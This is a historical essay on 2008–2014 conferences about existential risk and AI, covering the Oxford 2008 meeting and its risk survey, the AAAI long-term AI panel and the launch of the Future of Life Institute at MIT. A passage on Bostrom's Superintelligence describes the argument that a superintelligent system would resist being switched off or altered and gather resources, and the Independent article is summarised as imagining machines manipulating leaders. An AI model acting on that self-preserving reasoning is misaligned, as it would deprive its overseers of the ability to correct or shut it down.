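# Conferences on existential risk in the 2010s and the place of AI in them

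## The ideas and organisations behind the meetings

Between 2014 and 2017, scientists, technology entrepreneurs and writers met at a small set of conferences to discuss threats to humanity's survival. The best known took place at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in May 2014, in Puerto Rico in January 2015, at Google in California in the summer of 2015, and at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, in January 2017. Academics held smaller meetings in Cambridge in 2016 and Gothenburg in 2017. Artificial intelligence became the main subject of the most prominent conferences, whereas at a 2008 meeting on similar themes in Oxford, one of the twenty-one lectures was about it.

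Scientists had met to discuss human survival before the 2010s. Beard and Bronson (2023), in *A Brief History of Existential Risk*, describe how Bertrand Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash Conferences in 1957, where participants did background work for arms treaties such as the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Pugwash dealt with weapons that governments already owned, whereas much of the discussion in the 2010s was about machines that nobody had yet built. The participants therefore first had to argue that there was a danger at all, and their case depended heavily on what kind of danger they meant.

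### Existential and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk that would end humanity or permanently destroy its potential. A world dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow might qualify, even if people survived. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a world scale, whether or not humanity survives it. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković put the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage, as Baum (2009) noted in a review of their collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Existential risks differ from other global catastrophic risks in that humanity could not recover, and Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats*, treat them as the most severe of the group.

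An example with invented numbers shows why this matters for priorities. Suppose an influenza pandemic has a one in ten chance of killing 50 million people this century, and some new technology has a one in 10,000 chance of killing all seven billion people alive. People usually compare such risks by expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value times its probability. The pandemic's expected toll is 5 million deaths and the technology's is 700,000, so someone who ranks catastrophes by death toll will work on influenza. Someone concerned with existential risk will give the pandemic little weight, since the survivors would rebuild, and will work on the technology. If a trillion people would otherwise live in the future, a one in 10,000 chance of extinction adds an expected loss of 100 million future lives, twenty times the pandemic's expected toll.

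That last step assumes that lives which never begin count as losses, which many people deny, and that a figure like one in 10,000 means something for an event without precedent. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh concede that there is little data on such events and little chance to learn from past ones. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg pointed out in 2010 that when an estimated probability is very small, the chance of a mistake in the theory, the model or the arithmetic can be larger than the estimate. Philosophers have not settled the definition of existential catastrophe either. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, asks among other things whether it should refer to lost potential or to lost expected value. These differ when humanity could have had a splendid future but was never likely to reach it.

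### The four organisations

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 with money from James Martin, whose donations also set up the university's school for research on the problems of the century. Sandberg (2024), an insider, says openly that his history of the institute, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, is not unbiased. In the early years the institute had three salaried researchers besides its director. The European Union funded its first large project, on the ethics of human enhancement, and the staff sometimes took on less relevant topics to pay the bills.

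The institute turned to AI gradually. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risk, and the chapter on AI outgrew the rest. In January 2011 the institute held its first conference specifically on AI and gave attendees an early manuscript that had grown out of that chapter. In 2011 and 2012 it hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey to work on AI safety, meaning research on making AI systems do what people intend and avoid serious harm. AI had thus become a main concern in Oxford about three years before the wider public took notice. The institute later grew to about 40 staff. Oxford's philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Sandberg blames the faculty's bureaucracy.

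The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is older and developed outside the universities. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it on 27 July 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to Timelines' *Timeline of AI safety*. Its stated purpose was at first to build a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, and only later to reduce the risk from an unfriendly one. Both aims rested on the idea of an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise in machine intelligence as AI systems improve AI systems. The mathematician I. J. Good proposed this idea in 1965. "Singularity" is a looser word for the upheaval that might follow.

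From 2006 the institute ran the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that it says it founded with the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Tyler Emerson, who helped to open the first summit, pointed out to Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th* that it was formally a Stanford University event and that the institute was one of several sponsors. A typical summit had about 25 speakers over two days, and audiences regularly passed 800. The talks listed in MIRI's *Singularity Summit* range from regenerative medicine and personal genomics to a Russian project for immortality by 2045. Many of the speakers also appear at the later meetings. Bostrom spoke on AI and existential risk in 2006. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two of the founders of the AI company DeepMind, spoke in 2010, and the 2011 speakers included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and the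 MIT physicist Max Tegmark.

In December 2012 the institute sold the Summit, along with the name "Singularity", to Singularity University, a Californian training organisation that Kurzweil had co-founded. Luke Muehlhauser, then the institute's director, said in the buyer's announcement that the money would help the institute hire mathematicians and computer scientists (Singularity University, 2012). The institute took its new name on 30 January 2013 and said it wanted to avoid confusion with the buyer (MIRI, 2013). The best-known public forum for discussing the dangers of AI now belonged to an organisation with much broader interests, and the Summit's founders had turned to technical research.

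The philosopher Huw Price, the astronomer Martin Rees and Tallinn founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University in 2012. Price and Tallinn had met in a Copenhagen taxi the year before. Rees had attended the Pugwash Conferences in the 1980s and published *Our Final Century*, a book on the odds of civilisation surviving to 2100, in 2003. According to CSER's (2021) summary of an anniversary discussion, Tallinn recalled that the founders had three different visions: close links with the British government, more attention for the subject worldwide, and in-depth academic research.

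The centre had no premises or long-term funding when its founders announced it in November 2012, as its acting manager explained the next year in *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study*. A donation from Tallinn paid for its first activities, and FHI lent it the manager's time. Its eminent advisers included Stephen Hawking, who joined early, and by September 2014 also Tegmark and Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, according to the University of Auckland's *Sir Martin Rees on the Global Village Idiots* (2014). In the update, the manager also thanked members of the effective altruism community for advice. This movement uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and its members later hosted one of the larger meetings.

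The Future of Life Institute (FLI), in the Boston area, was the youngest of the four and organised the most famous conferences. Its founders were Tegmark, the psychologist Meia Chita-Tegmark, Tallinn, the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna. Timelines' *Timeline of Future of Life Institute* dates the founding to March 2014, while FLI's *Our history* gives May, the month of the public launch at MIT. FLI had no paid staff at first, and Krakovna coordinated a group of volunteers, according to its *About us*. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) reprinted FLI's mission statement, which refers to "safeguarding life" and "optimistic visions of the future" but does not mention AI.

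### The AAAI panel of 2008 to 2009

AI researchers had meanwhile held their own discussion. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, commissioned a panel on the long-term future of AI. He chaired it with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI's terms of reference included the prospect of machines that match or surpass human intelligence. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, among them Andrew Ng, Barbara Grosz and Tom Mitchell. The panel included Sebastian Thrun, who had spoken at the first Singularity Summit, but not Bostrom or Yudkowsky.

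The members split into three groups, which covered long-term concerns, shorter-term problems such as privacy and criminal misuse, and law and ethics. They worked by email and telephone for several months and met at Asilomar at the end of February 2009. The chairs chose Asilomar partly because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on precautions for recombinant DNA. But Horvitz and Selman (2009) wrote in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* that the comparison was limited, because the biologists had faced a sudden new power and had a moratorium in force, while AI researchers openly called their own progress disappointing.

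The chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and about any large-scale loss of control. The group on long-term concerns suggested telling the public how unlikely such outcomes were. But the panel also agreed that research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some members wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" so that one could study how likely it was. It is hard to know how many members dissented, or how strongly, because the interim report is the chairs' summary and contains no count of opinions.

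In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from 2015, Selman recalled that the panel saw no great urgency in 2009 and that its members found the warnings, which came from outside the field, alarmist. Five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds, mainly, in Selman's view, because machine perception had finally begun to work. Horvitz continued the panel's work with a programme of periodic studies planned to run for a century. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) traces that programme directly to the panel.

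### What changed in 2014

In January 2014 Google bought DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build general-purpose learning algorithms. The price remains uncertain. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* put it at $400 million, the agency report *Google buys artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* (2014) at between $400 million and $500 million, and Efrati's *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (2014) at more than $500 million. Efrati also reported, citing two people familiar with the deal, that Google had agreed to set up an ethics board to guard against abuse of the technology. Hassabis of DeepMind, who belonged to the circle around these meetings and had spoken at the Summit in 2010 and in Oxford in 2011, now worked with the resources of one of the world's largest companies.

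On 1 May Hawking, Tegmark, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicist Frank Wilczek published a warning in The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be "potentially our worst mistake in history". They argued that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a human brain does, that such machines could repeatedly improve their own design, and that hardly anyone was doing serious research on the consequences. They named CSER, FHI, MIRI and FLI as exceptions. Three of the four writers had ties to organisations they were recommending, though this does not weaken their argument. Hawking, Tegmark and Russell sat on CSER's advisory board, as University of Cambridge (2014) mentioned in passing in its piece on the article, and Tegmark was about to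 launch FLI.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which had begun as a chapter, came out in July. A superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. The central worry is that such a system would have a reason to resist being switched off or altered, because staying in operation and gathering resources would help it achieve its final goal, whatever that was. If it were much more capable than people, it might succeed, so its makers would have to get its goals right beforehand, perhaps at the first attempt. Timelines credits the point about staying in operation and gathering resources to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro. The argument is weaker if machine intelligence rises slowly, because people could then correct their mistakes along the way, so it mattered a great deal whether the AAAI panel had been right to doubt an intelligence explosion.

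The book became a bestseller, and FHI's income rose substantially afterwards, according to Sandberg. Musk also began to speak publicly about AI as a danger, and Timelines counts him and Hawking among those who brought AI safety to a mainstream audience that year.

### Reading the records of a meeting

The evidence on the conferences is mostly programmes, attendee lists, notes about funding, and participants' later writing. A subject's programme share, which can be worked out from the programme, is the fraction of a meeting's lectures or session hours given to it. AI's share at Oxford in 2008 was one in twenty-one, or about 5 per cent. This measures what the organisers planned, not what people discussed over dinner or what the audience thought most dangerous, which would take a survey to find out. Titles can also mislead. Of the 24 items that MIRI lists for the 2011 Summit, only Yudkowsky's,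 on open problems in "friendly" AI, is plainly about making AI safe. Tallinn's title, "Balancing the trichotomy: individual vs. society vs. universe", does not show whether the talk covered AI.

An attendee list is good evidence of who had the chance to meet whom and which professions were missing, but poor evidence of what attendees thought. The AAAI list, for example, does not show which panellists wanted more work on the intelligence explosion. Attendee lists also rarely include people who declined to come. Some organisers applied the Chatham House rule, under which participants may use what they heard at a meeting but may not reveal who said it, so the views of particular people at those meetings are known only where they chose to publish them.

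According to the funding note that Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh printed with papers from a CSER conference in Cambridge, the Templeton World Charity Foundation supported the meeting with a grant and FLI gave a supplementary one, so one of the four organisations helped to pay for another's conference. The note includes a disclaimer that the opinions are not necessarily those of either funder. It does not include the size of the grants or whether either funder had a say in the choice of speakers.

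## The Oxford conference of 2008 and its survey of risks

The Future of Humanity Institute held a conference on global catastrophic risks at Oxford's Saïd Business School from 17 to 20 July 2008. Bostrom and Ćirković organised it and launched their book on the subject there. Hughes (2008) wrote in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* that the aim was to bring together some of the book's authors, including himself. Ronald Bailey, science correspondent for the American magazine Reason, filed several dispatches. In *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?* he described the audience as small and reported that Bostrom thought this might be the first conference to consider the whole range of such risks. Bostrom argued for treating them together partly because supervolcanoes, asteroid strikes and nuclear wars could all cool the planet disastrously, and partly because policymakers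 need the wide view to set priorities.

The meeting is a good baseline for the later conferences because it covered so many risks and took place years before AI safety had a public following.

### The programme

There were 21 lectures, counting the keynote but not Bostrom's introduction or Ćirković's closing words. Judging by their titles, one was on AI, "(Artificial) Intelligence: The Wild Card" by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute. Four were on cosmic threats, two on nuclear weapons and two on disease and biotechnology. Nanotechnology, climate change, physics experiments, ecological disaster and social collapse had one each, and the diplomat Crispin Tickell gave the keynote on population, resources and the environment. The remaining six were about how people and institutions judge risks, and Yudkowsky gave one of those too. David Wood, a smartphone executive who attended, wrote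 in *Rationally considering the end of the world* that he found these six the most thought-provoking part of the meeting (Wood, 2008).

Measuring by time gives nearly the same result. The AI lecture had 50 of about 1,055 minutes, or 5 per cent, and the cosmic lectures had 185, or 18 per cent.

These shares are a poor guide to what worried people. The astronomers had a mature subject with a catalogue of measured objects. According to Reason's *It Came From Outer Space*, David Morrison of NASA told the audience that a survey had found 80 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids a kilometre or more across, and that none of those found was close in size to the one that probably killed the dinosaurs. William Napier was less reassuring, and argued that astronomers underrate dark comets, which might give only weeks or months of warning. The fourth cosmic lecture, by Fred Adams, covered the fading of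 the universe over trillions of years, a risk that people can hardly plan for. Sandberg, who spoke at the meeting, summed up the discussions a few days later in a blog post, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (Sandberg, 2008). Astronomical threats seemed to be receding, and the main existential concerns seemed to Sandberg to be biological weapons, nanotechnological weapons, superintelligence and "other bangs", meaning causes of extinction that nobody has thought of yet.

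Yudkowsky's summary in the Global Catastrophic Risks Conference's *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) mildly suggests that people may overlook intelligence, as a force for good or ill, because it is difficult to analyse. Judging by Bailey's closing dispatch for Reason, *The End of Humanity*, the lecture was blunter. Yudkowsky began with a diagram of all possible minds, in which human minds were a small dot, so that two AI systems could differ far more than people differ from chimpanzees. He argued that a machine running a million times faster than a brain would do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. It could also read and rewrite its own source code, and almost any goal would give it a reason to improve itself, so an intelligence explosion would follow. A friendly AI could help with all the other risks, but nobody knew how to pick one out of the space of possible minds, and Yudkowsky thought humanity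 would get only one attempt. He recommended mathematical research on the problem, which was his own institute's line of work, and Bailey called the recommendation "somewhat self-serving".

The speakers on nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, by contrast, acknowledged that neither was an existential risk. Bailey reported estimates that an all-out nuclear exchange would immediately kill between 133 and 286 million Americans and Russians and then cool the climate. That catastrophe is far better documented than anything in the AI lecture, but the speakers said people would survive it.

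### The survey

During the conference the organisers circulated an informal questionnaire. *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports the results. The organisers asked participants for their best guess at the chance that each of eight risks would kill at least a million people, kill at least a billion, or cause human extinction before 2100. They also asked for the overall chance of extinction. The table gives the median answers.

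| Risk before 2100 | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| All wars, including civil wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Biggest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Biggest nanotechnology accident | 5% | 1% | 0.5% |
| Biggest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
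| All acts of nuclear terrorism | 15% | 1% | 0.03% |
| Overall risk of extinction | – | – | 19% |

Molecular nanotechnology here means machines that build products atom by atom. Two speakers expected such machines within a couple of decades. The survey's list did not include climate change, asteroids or any other cosmic threat, despite the four lectures on cosmic threats. Participants could add their own risks, and several wrote in climate-induced disasters, resource shortages, a totalitarian world government, or unknown threats. Others suggested asteroids and comets, electromagnetic pulses, physics research, and contamination brought back by space probes.

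The median estimates for the eight extinction risks add up to 17.6 per cent, close to the overall figure of 19 per cent. The difference does not show how much risk the participants assigned to causes missing from the list, because the categories overlap (nuclear wars are also wars) and separate medians need not add up to the overall one.

### How the threshold changes the ranking

At a million deaths AI ranks seventh of the eight risks, with 10 per cent, ahead only of nanotechnology accidents. War comes first and natural pandemics second. At a billion deaths AI ties with natural pandemics for fifth place. At extinction it is joint first with nanotechnology weapons, and natural pandemics have dropped to seventh. So a health ministry and an institute for existential risk could accept every number in the table and still disagree completely about whether AI deserves attention. (A million deaths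 is also well below the conference book's threshold for a global catastrophe.)

AI rises in the ranking as the death threshold goes up because its median hardly falls. The median for nuclear war drops from 30 per cent to 10 and then to 1, while the median for AI drops from 10 per cent to 5 and stays there. Subtracting the extinction median from the median for at least a billion deaths gives a crude estimate of the probability participants assigned to a disaster that kills at least a billion people but leaves survivors: 9 percentage points for nuclear war and zero for AI.

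A reasonable argument supports this pattern. To cause extinction, a disaster must kill virtually everyone, in every environment where people live. In a later review, *Extinction of the human species*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) cites an estimate that war between Russia and the United States could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through crop failure, but still judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. A natural pandemic would have to reach nearly everyone and kill or sterilise nearly all of them, and Ó hÉigeartaigh knows of no credible work that shows how it could. A superintelligence that people could not control is different because it could go on acting against the survivors. Yudkowsky had made the same point in Oxford when he told the audience that there would be nowhere to hide. This depends on such a system being possible, which many AI researchers doubted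 in 2008. If it is possible, few scenarios involving it would probably stop at a billion deaths.

Baum (2020), in *Quantifying the probability of existential catastrophe*, makes the general point that the probability of a catastrophe depends on how severe it has to be to count, so an estimate must take severity into account. In this survey, the risk from AI ranked seventh at 10 per cent or first at 5 per cent, depending on the severity considered.

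It is tempting to go further and divide one median by another. Five per cent over 5 per cent is 1, which would mean that participants thought an AI disaster with a billion deaths was certain to kill everyone else too. The same sum gives one chance in ten for nuclear war and one in a hundred for a natural pandemic. But a ratio of medians need not describe what anybody believes. Imagine three participants:

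- The first puts a billion deaths from AI at 1 per cent and extinction at 0.01 per cent.
- The second puts both at 5 per cent.
- The third puts a billion deaths at 50 per cent and extinction at 5 per cent.

Both medians are 5 per cent, so their ratio is 1, yet only the second participant thinks that extinction would be certain after a billion deaths. The first would put the chance at one in a hundred and the third at one in ten. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, warn of a related problem. Combining a group's median for the arrival of superintelligence with its median for superintelligence then causing extinction can give a result substantially different from the group's median for extinction by superintelligence.

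The change in AI's rank is more reliable than the ratios because it does not depend on any such division. Small gaps within a column, such as AI's lead over war at the extinction threshold (5 per cent against 4), are too small to support much of a conclusion.

### How far to trust the numbers

Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the individual answers as grey dots but did not state how many people received the questionnaire or how many answered it. They wrote that readers should take the results "with a grain of salt" and listed several reasons.

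The survey's medians left out blank answers, although some people may have left a blank to mean zero. This could matter a good deal for AI, because some participants may have thought the risk too fanciful to put a number on. Suppose five people answer 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 per cent, and three more leave a blank because they think the chance is nil. The published median would be 5 per cent, but including the three zeros would lower it to 1.5 per cent.

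They also mentioned unpacking bias, the tendency to give a danger more weight once it is split into named parts, and the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely if examples come easily to mind. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter of the conference book, describes a 1979 study in which people's errors about causes of death correlated strongly, at 0.85 and 0.89, with how selectively two newspapers reported deaths. It is not obvious which way the availability heuristic would push an estimate for AI, because nobody had lived through an AI catastrophe but everyone in the room had been hearing vivid descriptions of the end of the world. Beard and colleagues point out that it is hard to stop participants at a conference from influencing one another's judgements, and averaging many guesses improves them only if the guesses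 are independent.

Yudkowsky was the only speaker from an organisation devoted to AI, and the chairs of the AAAI panel soon reported scepticism about the scenario he had described. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) later cited the survey's 19 per cent as the result of an informal poll of mainly academic experts, whose views were not necessarily representative. The survey is good evidence that a group of people who studied catastrophes already took extinction by AI seriously in 2008, but weak evidence of how likely it was.

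### Advice to policymakers

Participants also used the questionnaire to make recommendations to policymakers, mainly about the older dangers. Several argued for nuclear disarmament, or at least for arsenals too small to threaten humanity's existence. They also wanted smaller stocks of highly enriched uranium and weapons harder to launch by accident. On biotechnology, one option was a global body modelled on the UN's climate panel, and there was much interest in defences against misuse. Others proposed refuges, research on cyber security, and preparation for whole categories of disaster instead of single types.

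They disagreed about AI and nanotechnology. Some would not have funded such technologies at all. Others wanted crash programmes so that the right people would develop the technologies first, understand their dangers and use them against other risks. The same disagreement appears in Yudkowsky's lecture, which described AI as both a threat and the best hope of dealing with the other risks.

The day after the conference, 28 people, most of them from the meeting, attended a workshop on what governments could do. *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008) lists six recommendations, which cover severe catastrophes 10 to 50 years ahead, nuclear material, several disasters at once, climate adaptation, better forecasting methods and biological weapons. None mentions AI, although Yudkowsky was there. Bostrom opened the discussion and made specific proposals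 on biology and uranium, but he mentioned AI only as one of the book's topics. Two British officials also spoke. One, from the Cabinet Office, described a national register of risks that looked five years ahead, which would probably have excluded superintelligence. A participant objected that some of the greatest risks would not arise within even fifteen years.

### The press

Journalists gave AI more prominence than the programme did, at least in previews and the most colourful coverage. CNN's preview was headlined "Scientists: Humans and machines will merge in future", according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *National and International News Coverage*. The extract in *Bostrom and H+ profiled in CNN* (2008), from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, moves quickly from nuclear terrorism and asteroids to superintelligent machines, and quotes Bostrom on how a mistake with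 them could end the human species. Bostrom chaired that institute, which called the piece "extraordinarily warm". Bailey put "God-Like Artificial Intelligences" in the headline of his last dispatch. He disclosed that the Future of Humanity Institute had paid his travel expenses, and said it had set no conditions on his reporting.

Bostrom's own emphasis varied with the time frame. Two weeks before the conference, *Global catastrophic risks discussed by experts* (Patterson, 2008) reported on his interview for the radio series EarthSky. He ranked nuclear proliferation, biological weapons, pandemics, despotism and social collapse high among near- and medium-term dangers. Superintelligent machines and advanced nanotechnology came up separately, as risks from technologies still to be developed.

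In *The end of the world is not nigh*, published in the British magazine New Scientist, Brooks (2008) took the opposite tone from Bailey. He told readers that "we may never have been safer", and cited speakers who thought that the dangers from nuclear war, bioterrorism and asteroids were shrinking or under control. Brooks classed AI with nanotechnology among the threats that remained unquantifiable, and gave it one short sentence and a quotation from Yudkowsky. He did not mention the survey, in which at least half of respondents put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 19 per cent or more.

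## The launch of the Future of Life Institute at MIT in May 2014

The Future of Life Institute held its first public event, a panel discussion titled "The Future of Technology: Benefits and Risks", in an auditorium at MIT on the evening of Saturday 24 May 2014. It was a single two-hour session for the public, unlike the Oxford conference, which had lasted four days and consisted mostly of specialist lectures. The moderator was Alan Alda, the actor from M\*A\*S\*H, who had also presented the television series Scientific American Frontiers.

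Tegmark opened by contrasting the pop singer Justin Bieber with Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships were dropping small depth charges to force his submarine, the B-59, to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. In the best-known account, the captain wanted to fire it but needed Arkhipov's consent, and Arkhipov refused. An attack on the American fleet could easily have led to nuclear war. Bieber is famous all over the world, while few people have heard of Arkhipov, who may have saved many millions of lives, so fame is a poor guide to what matters for survival. Much of the story depends on one crew member's memories, and historians disagree about how close the captain came to firing. But Tegmark's contrast works even if the danger was smaller than the usual account suggests, because hardly anyone has heard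 of the incident.

### The panellists and their subjects

Arkhipov's story is about nuclear war, but nuclear weapons were not among the five panellists' subjects. The list below follows Tegmark's *FLI launch event @ MIT* (2014).

| Panellist | Position | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| George Church | Geneticist, Harvard Medical School | Synthetic biology |
| Ting Wu | Geneticist, Harvard Medical School | Personal genetics |
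| Andrew McAfee | Associate director, MIT Center for Digital Business | The "second machine age", economic bounty and disparity |
| Frank Wilczek | Physicist, MIT | Near-term AI and autonomous weapons |
| Jaan Tallinn | Founding engineer of Skype | Long-term AI and singularity scenarios |

Church's subject, synthetic biology, is the design and construction of genetic material. Church had invented machines that make many different pieces of DNA at once, which are useful both to a vaccine laboratory and to someone who wants to build a dangerous virus. Of the two genetic subjects, only synthetic biology has a plausible link to human extinction. Church also discussed biological intelligence, so the speakers on computing were not the only ones to address intelligence.

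Wu, who was concerned with how well the public understands genetics, directed the Personal Genetics Education Project (pgEd). In *The Future of Technology* (2014), pgEd announced that the organisers had invited her to discuss personal genetics, or what people can learn from their own DNA. A person whose test shows a raised risk of some disease has to decide what to do about it and whether to tell relatives. These serious questions have nothing to do with human extinction, and their place on the programme shows how broad the new institute's public agenda was.

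McAfee's subject was the effect of machines on jobs. In *The Second Machine Age*, he and Erik Brynjolfsson argued that computers were beginning to do for mental work what the steam engine had done for physical work. They expected society as a whole to become much richer (the "bounty"), but with the gains spread so unevenly that many workers could end up worse off even as the economy grew. A machine that does one job cheaply enough can replace the people who do it, so the argument does not depend on machines matching human intelligence in general.

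Wilczek and Tallinn covered the rest of AI. Wilczek discussed nearer-term issues, including autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person making the decision. Tallinn discussed the longer-term issue of superintelligence, which was also the subject of Yudkowsky's lecture in Oxford.

The three AI subjects closely match those of the article that Wilczek had written with Hawking, Russell and Tegmark for The Independent three weeks earlier. The four scientists discussed autonomous weapons as the near-term concern and mentioned that the UN and Human Rights Watch had advocated a treaty to ban them. For the medium term, they cited McAfee's book on wealth and economic dislocation. Looking further ahead, they imagined machines that could outwit financial markets, manipulate human leaders and develop weapons that people could not understand. They wrote that the effects of AI depend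 in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on whether anyone can control it at all.

A treaty could deal with autonomous weapons, and taxes or retraining might help people who lose their jobs, but none of these would give engineers a way to control a machine more capable than they are. That would take technical research of the kind MIRI was doing. Someone who agreed with the AAAI panel that an intelligence explosion was unlikely could accept everything said about weapons and jobs and still see little reason to worry about Tallinn's subject.

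The four scientists ended their article by urging people to ask what they could do now to "improve the chances of reaping the benefits and avoiding the risks" of AI. The organisers reused this phrase in their description of the MIT event, which pgEd reprinted, but applied it more broadly to technologies "from synthetic biology to artificial intelligence".

### AI's share of the programme

Three of the five panellists spoke about AI in some form, compared with one of the twenty-one lecturers at Oxford. This comparison exaggerates the change, because nobody at Oxford had lectured on automation and jobs or on autonomous weapons. Only Tallinn's subject corresponds to that of Yudkowsky's Oxford lecture, and the share for that subject alone rose from one in twenty-one to one in five. Part of the rise is also due to the panel's theme, since a panel on future technology has no reason to include asteroids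 or supervolcanoes. With only five speakers, a single invitation changes the share by 20 percentage points.

People close to the institute described the discussion as broad. CSER, whose people included Tallinn and Church, said it covered personal genetics, AI and how scientists can argue for safe technological progress. Krakovna's summary included bioengineering, personal genetics, autonomous weapons, the ethics of AI and the singularity.

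None of the five was an AI researcher. A physicist and a software entrepreneur presented the dangers of AI, and McAfee studied its effects on business and the economy. Warnings from outside the field had not impressed the AAAI panel. The MIT panel could introduce the subject to the public, but it was unlikely to persuade researchers who thought outsiders misunderstood their work. However, the institute had Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, on its advisory board.

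In its notice of the event, the Future of Humanity Institute described Tallinn, Church, Alda and Wilczek as board members of the Future of Life Institute, which leaves McAfee and Wu as the only people on stage from outside the new organisation.

### What the founders planned

A week after the launch, CSER reprinted the institute's mission statement. The mission was to "catalyze and support research and initiatives" for safeguarding life, and to look for positive ways for humanity to steer its own course. Almost any project on the future could fit that description. The Future of Humanity Institute's notice was more specific, describing the purpose as responsible innovation and the reduction of existential risk.

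Krakovna gave more detail soon after the event, in an announcement on an online forum whose readers already took existential risk seriously. The founders wanted a hub on the American East Coast, and volunteers were meeting to brainstorm and choose projects. Her two examples of possible projects were improving Wikipedia's coverage of existential risk, and bringing AI researchers together to develop safety guidelines and make AI safety a more mainstream subject. So the founders were already planning to approach AI researchers, who had been absent from the stage at MIT, and they did so at their first conference, in Puerto Rico the following January.

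Some, but not all, of the evidence fits the view that the broad agenda was only a public face for an organisation about AI. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark had visited MIRI while Tegmark was promoting a book, and he had asked how he could help with existential risk. Krakovna called the new institute a sister organisation to MIRI, FHI and CSER. She also said that MIRI, now devoted to technical research, had explicitly left public outreach to the other three. The new institute would do more outreach than research, and its contacts at Harvard and MIT suited it to that.

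Krakovna told a reader who suggested lines of research that a young organisation should avoid narrowing its scope too early, which makes more sense if the founders had not yet settled on AI. They were interested in biological risks and had recruited Church as an adviser, but they had fewer obvious partners in that field. When another reader asked which organisation would make the best use of a donation against the existential risks of artificial biology, Krakovna had a long list of candidates but could not single one out. For AI, a donor could already choose MIRI. A small group of volunteers could more easily add to existing work than start a field from nothing, and this may have drawn the institute towards AI whatever its members thought about the relative size of the risks.

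One reader objected that four closely connected organisations working on existential risk ought to be debating one another's conclusions, and that the new one seemed likely to promote conclusions the others had already reached. Krakovna asked what the organisations might be expected to disagree about. The reader replied that intelligent people who thought about AI were unlikely to reach exactly MIRI's conclusions, and asked whether the institute would work with people who disagreed with MIRI on important points. This was a fair question, since the institute hoped to win over AI researchers and many of them did disagree with MIRI. Outreach that only repeated MIRI's case would have met the same scepticism as before, but a meeting where researchers could dispute that case might change minds on either side.

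The advisory board helped with publicity. Besides Russell, Church and Hawking, it included Alda and another actor, Morgan Freeman, both of whom Tegmark already knew. Freeman was appearing that spring in *Transcendence*, the film about machine superintelligence that the article in The Independent had begun with. When a reader wondered why an actor was on a scientific advisory board, Krakovna replied that Freeman was an experienced science communicator who could advise on outreach. Krakovna also said that the board's local members came to the institute's meetings and that some of the others worked on projects remotely.

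### Six months later

By the autumn the institute's news was mostly about AI. Of the six press and research items in Galef's *November 2014 Newsletter*, four were about AI, one was about biosecurity, and one announced the winners of an essay contest. The AI items mainly covered the views of well-known people: Musk, Bostrom and Hawking in the newspapers, and Russell in an online debate on "the myth of AI".

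The biosecurity item, from FHI staff who had attended a meeting in London, was much more concrete. The White House had imposed a moratorium on gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. The moratorium had stopped about 12 American projects. One of the major groups working on H5N1 bird flu had still not vaccinated its own researchers, and the international convention on biological weapons had no means of enforcement. These were existing failures that a government or a laboratory could start to correct at once, but nobody as famous as Musk or Hawking was publicizing them.

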